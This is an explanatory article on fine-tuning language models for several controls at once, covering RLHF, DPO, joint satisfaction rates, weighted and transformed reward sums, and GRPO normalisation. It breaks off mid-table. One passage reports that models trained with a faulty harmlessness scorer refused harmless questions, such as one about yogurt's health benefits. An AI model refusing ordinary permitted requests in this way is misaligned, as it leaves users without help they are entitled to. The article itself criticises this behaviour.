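# Satisfying several preference and safety controls at once in fine-tuned language models

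## What is a control, and how is a language model tuned to satisfy one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text to continue passages plausibly. A plausible continuation may still be insulting, dangerous or useless, so developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it again on far less data to shift it towards answers with the properties they want.

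People who fine-tune language models usually want several properties at once. A *control* is one requirement on a model's output together with the method for scoring it. The definition includes the scoring method because a training procedure can't use the phrase "low toxicity" on its own; it needs a particular classifier that returns a number for each answer. The theory for a single control is well understood and includes an exact formula for the model that tuning aims to produce. Much of the difficulty with several controls is already visible in that formula, so the single case comes first.

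### A story-writing assistant for children

A publisher might offer a story-writing assistant for ten-year-olds. A child asks for a story, say about a wolf who is afraid of the dark, and the model writes it. The publisher wants every story to satisfy four controls: safety, toxicity, age-appropriateness and rater preference.

Safety covers stories that might lead a child into harm, such as one whose heroine wins at hide-and-seek by climbing into an old refrigerator. To build a safety scorer, developers collect pairs of responses in which experts have marked safety violations, and train a network on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes such a scorer, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released language model, and trained on adversarial prompts. The paper's helpfulness scorer uses the 70-billion-parameter version and is trained on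 general conversation, instruction following and reasoning data.

The refrigerator story contains no insults, threats or obscenity, so a toxicity classifier would pass it. This is why toxicity is a separate control. Developers can use an existing toxicity scorer, such as Detoxify, which returns a number close to 0 for harmless text.

An answer can be true and well meant but still not age-appropriate. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of a medically accurate answer, with adult detail, to a child who asks how babies are made. Its benchmark for ages 7 to 11 therefore scores content safety and developmental appropriateness separately, each from 1 to 5. Of 6,500 answers to questions that gave no hint of a child, 88.0% showed a developmental mismatch. The judge was itself a language model, and was stricter on average than the six others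 it was compared with, so the exact figure deserves some caution. What is suitable also depends on the child's age, and another benchmark, *SproutBench* (2025), has separate lists of risk behaviours for ages 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18. A scorer for this control does not have to use comparisons. In *Age Recommendation from Texts and Sentences for Children*, Rahman, Lecorvé and Béchet (2023) trained networks to predict a recommended age, with a mean absolute error of 0.98 on whole texts and 1.83 on single sentences.

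The last control is rater preference. The publisher pays adults to read two stories written for the same request and pick the one they like better.

Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) built a real system similar to this imaginary one. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, they tuned three 8-billion-parameter models to write stories for American pupils in kindergarten through second grade. They scored each of 2,580 training stories on readability, fluency, coherence, syntactic complexity and toxicity, using Detoxify to measure toxicity. In one experiment, they rescaled the five scores to run from 0 to 1, averaged them, and gave stories with a higher average more weight in training. None of the five measures is a human preference. The researchers considered the standard method for learning from preferences but judged their sample too small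 for it.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The reward model is trained on comparisons between responses, partly because people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

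*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs of responses per ranking. The researchers took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained the rest to output a single number that was higher for the response the labeller had ranked higher in each pair.

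To turn this into a training rule they needed an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two stories with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A story that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair contributes a loss of about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred story two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected story two points higher. In the second case, the training step pushes the scores towards the right order.

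This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two stories written for a prompt about wolves. Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7 and 6, but their difference is still 1, so the predicted preference is still 73% and the loss is unchanged. For any function f of the prompt alone, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) fit the comparisons equally well, so the data don't determine which f the trained network ends up with. Rafailov and colleagues call reward functions that differ only by such an f equivalent.

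A score learned from comparisons is hard to use as a pass mark. If both wolf stories would give a ten-year-old nightmares, the labeller still picks the milder one, and the data doesn't record that both should have failed. Comparisons of this sort don't support a rule such as "accept everything above zero", or the claim that a wolf story with score 7 is better than a moon story with score 2. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average, but this fixes one constant for all prompts and leaves the prompt-by-prompt shifts unchanged. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate safety model for each property and sets targets as improvements over the starting model's average. The prompt-dependent shift f(x) cancels in that difference. Toxicity classifiers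 and age predictors do not have this problem because their training labels refer to a fixed scale, so the publisher's four scores are not all the same kind of number.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. It therefore measures how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how serious the difference between the responses is. A mild fault that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a serious one over which labellers disagree. Labellers disagree fairly often. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy.

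### Tuning the model against the score

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows why training a language model only to maximise its score from a reward model fails. The model with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, so every child who asks for a wolf story gets the same one. A better reward model would not help, because even a perfect one has a highest-scoring response, and any probability placed on other responses lowers the average reward.

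RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from the *reference model*, the model from which the tuning starts. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that the model writes to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each response the model writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model, and average. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. It grows without limit as the model starts to write things that the reference model would practically never write, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe this as a guard against degenerate text that happens to please the reward model. The reference model stays frozen throughout. The number β sets the price: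 a large β keeps the model close to its starting point, a small β lets it chase reward.

This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, the best possible model is

model(y) proportional to reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses, written Z(x), turns it into probabilities. To prove that the resulting distribution, the target, is the solution, we first solve its formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(target/reference) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves β log Z(x) − β × KL(model ‖ target). Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when the model equals the target.

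Tuning reweights what the reference model already does. Suppose the reference model writes two wolf stories equally often, and their rewards are 2 and 1. At β = 1, the tuned model writes the higher-reward story 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a story zero probability, so does the tuned model, whatever the story's reward. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x). The comparisons don't determine this shift, but that doesn't matter as long as there is only one score and no threshold.

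Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses, scores them and gradually adjusts the network towards the target without ever computing the whole target. If a tuned model misbehaves, either the developers defined the wrong target or the training fell short of the right one, and the two problems need different fixes.

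Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the rearranged formula, in which the reward equals β log(model/reference) plus a term in Z(x), into the Bradley–Terry model. Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference between two responses, just as f(x) did. The resulting loss uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute: −log σ(β log[model(preferred)/reference(preferred)] − β log[model(rejected)/reference(rejected)]). Training on it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, with no sampling during training and no reinforcement learning. It still penalises drifting because, as *A Survey of Direct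 Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference model is part of the loss. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement-learning versions.

*Controlled generation* adjusts the main model's next-token probabilities as it writes, without changing its weights. At each step, an attribute scorer estimates which possible tokens lead towards text that meets the control. The procedure raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities accordingly and draws the next token from the result. Korbak and colleagues treat such methods as another way of approximating the same target as RLHF, by simulating it during generation instead of training a network to imitate it. The simplest related method is to discard an unacceptable story and generate a new one, which requires judging only finished text. Token-by-token steering has to score unfinished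 text, such as "The wolf pushed open the cellar door and", when the story may still turn out gentle or gruesome. Steering methods differ mainly in how they obtain that score.

### Two controls in one small table

Two of the publisher's controls are enough to show what happens when a model has to satisfy more than one. Control A is that raters like the story, and control B is that the story is suitable for a ten-year-old. For simplicity, a story either passes or fails each control. Suppose the reference model's stories are distributed as follows.

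| Reference model's stories | B: suitable for a ten-year-old | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| A: raters like it | 10% | 40% |
| Raters do not like it | 40% | 10% |

The numbers are invented for a case in which the adult raters enjoy dark twists and long sentences, so most of the stories they like are unsuitable for a child. Half the stories pass A and half pass B. If passing A and passing B were independent, a quarter of the stories would pass both, but here the *joint satisfaction rate*, the share of responses that pass every control, is only 10%.

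We now tune for A alone, with a reward of 1 for a story that raters like and 0 for one that they do not, and choose β so that exp(1/β) is 9, which makes β about 0.46. The formula multiplies the top row by 9 and leaves the bottom row unchanged. The weights become 90 and 360 in the top row and 40 and 10 in the bottom row. Dividing by their total, 500, gives 18% for both controls, 72% for A only, 8% for B only and 2% for neither. Raters now like 90% of the stories, but the share suitable for a ten-year-old has dropped from 50% to 26%, although the reward did not depend on B. The joint satisfaction rate has risen from 10% to 18%, but a smaller β cannot raise it above 20%, because tuning for A leaves the share of liked stories that are suitable at one in five. Real controls can also move in opposite directions, as in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), where tuning raised a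 model's score on a preference test by 9.1 points while its accuracy in following checkable instructions fell.

### Three questions, and a word with two meanings

The publisher now faces three problems that are easily confused. The first is how to combine the scores. Shen and colleagues took a plain average, so a story's fluency can offset its being too hard to read. A single ranking by human labellers also combines several criteria, though less visibly. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in their training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that the usual pipeline commits everyone to one average preference chosen by the developer.

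Another question is how to keep earlier gains. If a publisher tunes a model to reduce toxicity this month and for age-appropriateness the next, the exponent in the second round contains only the age-appropriateness score. Any effect of the earlier control that remains comes through the reference model.

The remaining problem is that the rules can change. The publisher may decide to allow stories about a grandparent's death, or may open the assistant to six-year-olds, but its scorers learned from labels that people gave under the old rules. Scorers can also become unavailable. Perspective, the service that Ouyang and colleagues used to measure toxicity, will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help with migration. Even a good method for combining four scores does not identify which scorers to rebuild.

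The field uses "policy" for two different things. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and because a language model chooses tokens, researchers such as Huang and colleagues call the model itself the policy. Elsewhere, the word means written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) defines a response's safety score as the degree to which it adheres to a "content policy spec", and *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a scorer that takes rules in ordinary language as part of its input so that it can adapt to new "safety policies". "The policy changed after training" could therefore mean that somebody altered a network's weights or edited a document. From here on, "policy" refers only to written rules. A *compliance policy* is the set of written rules for which outputs a deployed model may give, and what developers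 tune is called the model.

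## How often do controls conflict, and how often are all of them met?

In the two-control table above, half of the reference model's stories pass one control and half pass the other, but only 10% pass both. The 10% can't be calculated from the two pass rates, because they don't show which stories failed. The same problem arises when the pass rates are much higher.

Suppose the publisher's finished assistant passes each of its four controls on 95% of stories. If the same 5% of stories fail all four, the joint satisfaction rate is 95%. If no story fails more than one control, 4 × 5% = 20% of stories fail, and the joint rate is 80%. The joint rate can fall anywhere between these two values, and would be 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, if the controls were independent.

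For k controls with pass rates p₁ to pₖ, the limits are known as the Fréchet bounds:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)] ≤ joint rate ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₖ

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. In the publisher's case, independent failures would give a joint rate close to the lower limit, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. The range widens as the number of controls grows. If ten controls are each met 95% of the time, the joint rate can be from 50% to 95%, and it would be 60% if the controls were independent.

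The average pass rate is even less informative than the individual rates. A model that passes three controls every time and the fourth 80% of the time averages 95%, but its joint rate, the share of responses that pass all four, is 80%. Measuring the joint rate requires checking every control on the same responses.

Even this count can be wrong, because the scorers' mistakes add up. If every story were faultless but each of the four scorers wrongly rejected 5% of them at random, the measured joint rate would be 81.5% instead of 100%.

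### Measured joint rates

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, counted how often generated text met two controls at once, sentiment and topic. A QLoRA module is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays frozen and can later attach or remove. If modules combined well, a developer could train one per control and attach only the ones a product needed. The researchers trained modules on sentiment and topic datasets and attached them to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They combined the modules without further training, by averaging their weights, averaging their outputs or adding their outputs.

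The test prompts were 35 sentence openings and a set of image captions, either whole or cut to the first few words. For each prompt, the model wrote a text for each of the eight combinations of two sentiments and four topics. Three classifiers voted on the sentiment and three on the topic, and a text counted as a success only if both majority labels matched the request. A model that ignored the request would succeed 12.5% of the time.

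The original models succeeded 19–20% of the time and the combined modules 21–27%. On Llama 3 8B, a module trained only for sentiment reached 25.7%, more than any of the six combinations that also included topic training.

The best combination added the outputs of a sentiment module and a topic module on Llama 3.1 8B. Lorandi and Belz also tested it on each control separately, so we can compare how often it met both controls with how often it would have if success on one were independent of success on the other.

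| Prompts | Sentiment only | Topic only | Product of the two | Both requested, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence openings | 75.6% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 34.4% |
| Whole captions | 62.9% | 35.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Shortened captions | 71.8% | 49.8% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The joint rate is below the product in every row. This comparison is rough because the model wrote different texts for the separate tests, and those tests averaged the three classifiers instead of taking a vote. The shortfall may reflect the difficulty of following two instructions at once as well as any conflict between the controls.

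According to Lorandi and Belz, papers on controlling several attributes tend to report the average success rate for single attributes, typically 71–92%. They contrast this with the 2023 paper on the MacLaSa method, which counted a text as a success only if both labels were correct and reported 18–59%. With two controls, an average of 71% could mean that anywhere from 42% to 71% of the texts were right on both. A rate of 18% on both is possible only if the average is 59% or lower, so the different ways of counting can't explain the whole gap, and the systems or their test sets must have differed too.

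Sentiment and topic are coarse labels, but a publisher may want a story that is slightly funny and very polite. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested this finer control in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They prompted three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write at five levels of a concept, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). GPT-4.1 compared the texts two at a time, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between the requested levels and GPT-4.1's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, and 0 means it was unrelated to the request. They then repeated the test with a level for a second concept in the same prompt, using pairs that should be separable, such as humour and persuasiveness.

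For stories, Llama's correlation for humour fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a fixed level of persuasiveness, while Qwen's hardly changed, from 0.92 to 0.90. The concepts, task and judge were the same, so a story can evidently meet both controls, and the difference comes from the models. Gemma's correlation for formality in arguments was almost the same with and without a set level of assertiveness (0.97 and 0.98), but its correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set politeness.

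However, a poor result with two controls doesn't always mean that they conflict. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02 even before a second concept was added. The experiment covers only prompting, so fine-tuned models might do better. Its correlations also measure each concept separately, so they don't show how often a text had both levels right.

### Predicting conflict before training

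Developers who could predict which pairs of controls conflict would know when to expect one model to satisfy both. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried two low-compute measurements on seven pairs, each combining helpfulness with one other property.

The *preference-pair conflict rate* is the share of response pairs in the training data for which the response preferred under one control differs from the one preferred under the other. It excludes pairs that are tied under either control. For two unrelated controls, the rate would be about half.

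To calculate the *reference-model score correlation*, the researchers have the reference model generate one new answer to each test prompt, use a reward model to score the answers on both controls, and correlate the two sets of scores. A high value means that answers that score well on one control also tend to score well on the other.

Tsoi and Dönmez then trained models with MODPO, a form of DPO with an adjustable weight between the two controls, and checked which weights raised both scores above the reference model's. Four of the control pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and three from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. For verbosity, they trained both towards longer answers and towards shorter ones.

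| Control paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | two of five |
| HelpSteer: verbosity | −0.16 | 0.23 | one |
| HelpSteer: concision | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
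| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

The HelpSteer results fit the predictions well at the extremes. Correctness and helpfulness almost never conflicted, and training improved both even at a weight of 0.1, where nearly all the emphasis was on correctness. Helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Concision conflicted with helpfulness on 77% of pairs, and changing the weight only traded one for the other. When the researchers cut the maximum training length from 2,048 tokens to 512, which excluded many of the pairs, one weight did improve both.

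The correlation was less informative for concision and verbosity. It was slightly positive for concision and slightly negative for verbosity, which suggests that concision is easier to combine with helpfulness, but concision conflicted with helpfulness more often than verbosity did. The two measurements can disagree because human raters assessed the dataset's responses, while a reward model assessed the reference model's answers.

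On UltraFeedback, both measurements wrongly indicated that all three pairs of controls were compatible, although the second control's score fell at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of the problem to how the trained models wrote. Some models averaged around 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of those models' answers repeated a four-word sequence.

The researchers then generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on repetition. Answers became about half as long. The HelpSteer scores barely changed, but on UltraFeedback the scores for both controls rose by 0.10 to 0.15, much closer to the values predicted from the correlations. At least part of the apparent conflict therefore probably came from rambling answers. This doesn't prove that the controls are compatible, because the penalty changed the content of the answers as well as their length, and the same reward model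 scored both versions.

The evidence for the predictors is promising but limited to four pairs of human-rated controls, a 7-billion-parameter model and one training run per setting. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained the second control's reward model only on pairs where the controls disagreed. For instruction-following, this brought the model close to a trade-off but did not produce one, so the conflict rate alone does not determine the outcome.

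Both measurements also describe how controls rank outputs, whereas a compliance policy usually requires outputs to pass each control. Two wolf stories may both be suitable and popular with raters, while the controls rank them in opposite orders. This counts as a conflict, even though the publisher could accept either story.

### Conflict that comes from the scorer

Researchers can also compute a conflict rate from two reward models, without any labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measures how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. The responses come from a fine-tuned model not yet trained for any of the controls. Agreement by chance is again 50%.

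| Data | Pair of controls | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant dialogues) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails (mostly harmful requests) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit summaries | Quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

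Harmlessness and helpfulness disagree on about 74% of pairs, nearly as often as concision and helpfulness did in HelpSteer. For summaries, the quality and faithfulness scores are almost unrelated, and a developer has little to trade off. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality scorer with another that agreed with the faithfulness scorer 43.8% of the time, even models trained separately for different weightings scored similarly.

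The table measures conflict between particular scorers, which may differ from conflict between the properties they are named after. Lee and colleagues describe the humour scorer as a classifier that rates brief, casual replies above long explanations. Helpfulness scorers tend to give thorough replies higher scores. Some of the measured conflict between humour and helpfulness may therefore be due to reply length.

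The harmlessness scorer has a clearer fault. Models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The scorer used in training scored these refusals highly, but a different harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalized them. Refusing such questions makes nobody safer, so the conflict with helpfulness in this case comes entirely from the scorer.

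The same scorer causes less trouble on BeaverTails, because most of the requests are harmful and refusing them is appropriate. Yet the agreement rates for the two datasets are almost identical. We don't know how much of the disagreement on HH-RLHF comes from the fault in the scorer, since Lee and colleagues measured the disagreement before training had produced these refusals. But a developer evidently can't tell from an agreement rate of 26% whether to look for a compromise or a better scorer. Scoring the same responses with an independent model, as Lee and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

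### Refusals and safe alternatives

Harmlessness and helpfulness sometimes conflict, though less often than a comparison between obeying a harmful request and refusing it would suggest. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* from models they tuned in different ways. Two reward models scored the responses, and higher is better in both columns.

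| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.6 | −30.3 |
| | Refuses | −0.5 | 15.1 |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses, offers guidance on collecting data lawfully | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| | Refuses and warns about the law | −5.1 | 18.5 |
| Help with inciting attacks on a rival party | Refuses, suggests ways to debate policy | 7.1 | 14.7 |
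| | Refuses in one sentence | −8.7 | 5.8 |

The request for the address creates a real conflict. The harm comes from the information the user wants, so no response can supply it safely.

In the phishing website example, the two controls still rank the responses differently, but the choice is much easier. The safe alternative scores 16.9 points higher than the bare refusal on helpfulness and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. If the pass marks were 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, the safe alternative would pass both controls and the bare refusal only one. In the last example, the safe alternative scores higher on both controls, so they don't conflict.

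These examples suggest why there can appear to be a limit on how safe and helpful a model can be at once. As the formula in the previous section shows, tuning reweights what the reference model already writes. Suppose that the reference model either complies with harmful requests or refuses them without offering anything else. Compliance fails the safety control and a bare refusal fails the helpfulness control, so the joint satisfaction rate is zero, and no choice of weights or β can raise it. If one response in a hundred is a safe alternative, tuning can make such responses more common. A developer whose model never writes safe alternatives needs new kinds of response in the training data more than a better balance between the scores. However, Vu and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how many apparent conflicts a safe alternative would resolve.

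Some conflicts are almost uninformative. When asked for the senator's address, two of the tuned models refused with the same closing sentence. One refusal scored 0.25 points lower on helpfulness and 2.69 points higher on harmlessness than the other. A conflict rate gives this pair the same weight as the choice between refusing and disclosing the address, where the scores differ by 10 and 45 points.

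Conflict rates are also hard to compare when the number of controls differs. Vu and colleagues call a pair conflicting if at least two controls disagree about it. Two unrelated controls would conflict on 50% of pairs, four on 87.5%, and five on about 94%, because adding controls creates more chances to disagree. Among the pairs that their method chose for labelling, conflicts made up 50–60% on a safety dataset with two controls, 29–44% on UltraFeedback with four, and 58–80% on HelpSteer with five. HelpSteer has the highest conflict rate of the three, but its controls still agree more than five unrelated ones would. The method also tends to pick conflicting pairs, so the rates in a random sample would probably be lower.

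Other researchers have treated pairs on which the controls disagree as noise and removed them from the training data. Vu and colleagues tested this approach on their own method, which selects which pairs to have labelled and under which control. They compared it with a filtered version that could select only pairs on which all the controls agreed. Each version used 1,800 labels. The filtered version had the lower average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

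Their explanation is that when two controls disagree about a pair, the model's own preference can't match both, so at least one of the labels will correct it. When the controls agree, the model may already prefer the same response, and then the label teaches it little. The result is limited because the reward models that supplied the labels also graded the trained models. It is also an average over controls, so it doesn't show how many individual responses satisfied all of them.

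## Why is adding the reward scores together not enough?

The simplest way to tune a model for several controls is to multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and use the total as the reward. For two controls the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y)

Turning several scores into one number is called *scalarisation*, and the most common way to do it is a weighted sum. The rest of the training procedure is the same as for one control.

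Reward models trained separately on comparisons have no common zero or scale. Differences in zero are harmless when the scores are added, because a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels in the formula for the tuned model. Differences in scale matter more, because the gaps between scores reflect how consistently labellers chose. If labellers nearly always agree about which wolf story is more fun but often disagree about which is more suitable for a ten-year-old, the scores for fun will be further apart and will dominate an equally weighted sum. The publisher can give fun a smaller weight, but can't tell from the comparisons how much smaller it should be.

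Even when the scores are on comparable scales, a high score on one control can make up for failure on another. Suppose a score of 0 on either control means a story is as good as some acceptable comparison story. One story scores +6 for rater preference and −3 for suitability, and another scores +1 on both. The totals are 3 and 2, so the unsuitable story scores higher overall. At β = 1, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other story's by 2.7.

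The Bradley–Terry model shows why this is a bad exchange. Raters would choose a story with a score of +6 over the comparison story 99.75% of the time, and raising the score to +9 would increase this only to 99.99%. Lowering the suitability score from 0 to −3 would reduce the chance that raters prefer the story on suitability from 50% to 4.7%. These two changes cancel in an equally weighted sum.

Doubling the weight on suitability corrects this pair, since the totals become 0 and 3, but a story scoring +10 and −3 would still win with a total of 4. For any fixed positive weights, a large enough surplus on one control outweighs a given failure on the other. Lagrange multipliers automatically raise a control's weight while that control falls short, but the reward at each training step is still a weighted sum.

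### Rewarding responses that are good on every control

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different reward from an explicit goal. They want the tuned model to write what the reference model would write if it wrote only good responses. A response is good, by their definition, if labellers would prefer it to a chosen comparison response for the same prompt. Writing c(x) for the comparison response's score, the Bradley–Terry model gives

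P(good) = σ(r(x, y) − c(x))

By Bayes' rule, the reference model's good responses follow a distribution proportional to reference(y) × P(good). The exact solution for RLHF, proportional to reference(y) × exp(reward/β), matches this at β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of P(good):

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − c(x))

Other values of β raise P(good) to the power 1/β. Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Centring, or subtracting c(x), is essential because a prompt-dependent shift f(x) no longer cancels once the score has passed through a nonlinear function. Since r and c both contain the shift, the subtraction removes it.

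With several controls, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent for a given response, the probability of this is the product of the probabilities for each control. Each transformed score is the logarithm of one of these probabilities, so adding the scores gives the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every control.

In the example, the story with +6 and −3 now gets log σ(6) + log σ(−3), or about −3.05, and the story with +1 on both gets about −0.63. Their probabilities of being good on both controls are 4.7% and 53%, so at β = 1, tuning now favours the second story by a factor of 11. The slope of the transformation is 0.95 at −3 and 0.0025 at +6, so a small increase in the first story's suitability score raises its total far more than the same increase in its score for pleasing raters.

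The independence assumption requires only that, for a given story, knowing the verdict on popularity doesn't help predict the verdict on suitability. Popularity and suitability can still be related across stories. Wang and colleagues need some assumption of this kind because separate scores don't show how the judgements interact. Without it, the second story's 73% on each control would mean only that its probability of satisfying both is between 46% and 73%.

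The transformed sum still lets a high score on one control partly make up for a low score on another. It gives the same rank to a story with a 50% chance of being good on each of two controls and a story with a 100% chance on the first and 25% on the second, because both have a joint probability of 25%. But each transformed score has a maximum of zero, so once a control is level with the comparison response, raising its raw score further can add at most 0.69 to the total.

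The choice of comparison response determines how much each control influences tuning, as the weights do in a weighted sum. If the comparison response scores low on a control, that control soon approaches its ceiling and tuning concentrates on the others. When tuning for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the comparison. A refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so for helpfulness they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt.

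In their main experiment, the researchers tuned a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the joint satisfaction rate as the share of responses that beat the starting model's median on both controls, according to a larger reward model not used in the tuning. For the ordinary weighted sum, they tried nine weightings and reported the best. The transformed sum still had a higher rate at every distance from the starting model, and the gap became large far from it, where the ordinary sum's rate fell.

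They also compared the two sums without any tuning, by drawing up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined score. The transformed sum did better again, so at least part of its advantage comes from ranking responses better rather than from easier training. In a separate test on helpfulness, centring alone changed nothing, as expected from the formula, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. The evidence covers only two controls and one small model. The judging model was also trained on the same comparison data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

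### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta had used a simpler rule the year before in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). It trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, put their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and used only one of the two scores for each response. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw out an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

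Under this rule, extra helpfulness can't raise the reward of a response whose safety score is 0.05. But the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set. Of the responses it flagged, 89% were unsafe.

The rule still requires the two scales to match. Suppose the model writes two answers to an ordinary prompt. One scores 0.14 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and the other scores 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. The first answer's reward is its safety score, 0.14, and the second answer's reward is its helpfulness score, 0.1. The unsafe answer gets the higher reward, even though the rule never adds the two scores.

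### What GRPO loses when it normalises the total

Many developers now tune models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm (the "policy" is the model). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO scores each response, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

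Developers with several controls usually add the scores first and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) showed that this loses information. Take a group of two stories and two pass/fail controls. If the first story fails both controls and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second story passes both controls instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore reinforces the second story equally whether it passes one control or both.

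GDPO instead normalises each control's scores within the group and then adds the results. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of controls. Before this rescaling, the advantages for two stories are as follows.

| Controls passed by the two stories | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
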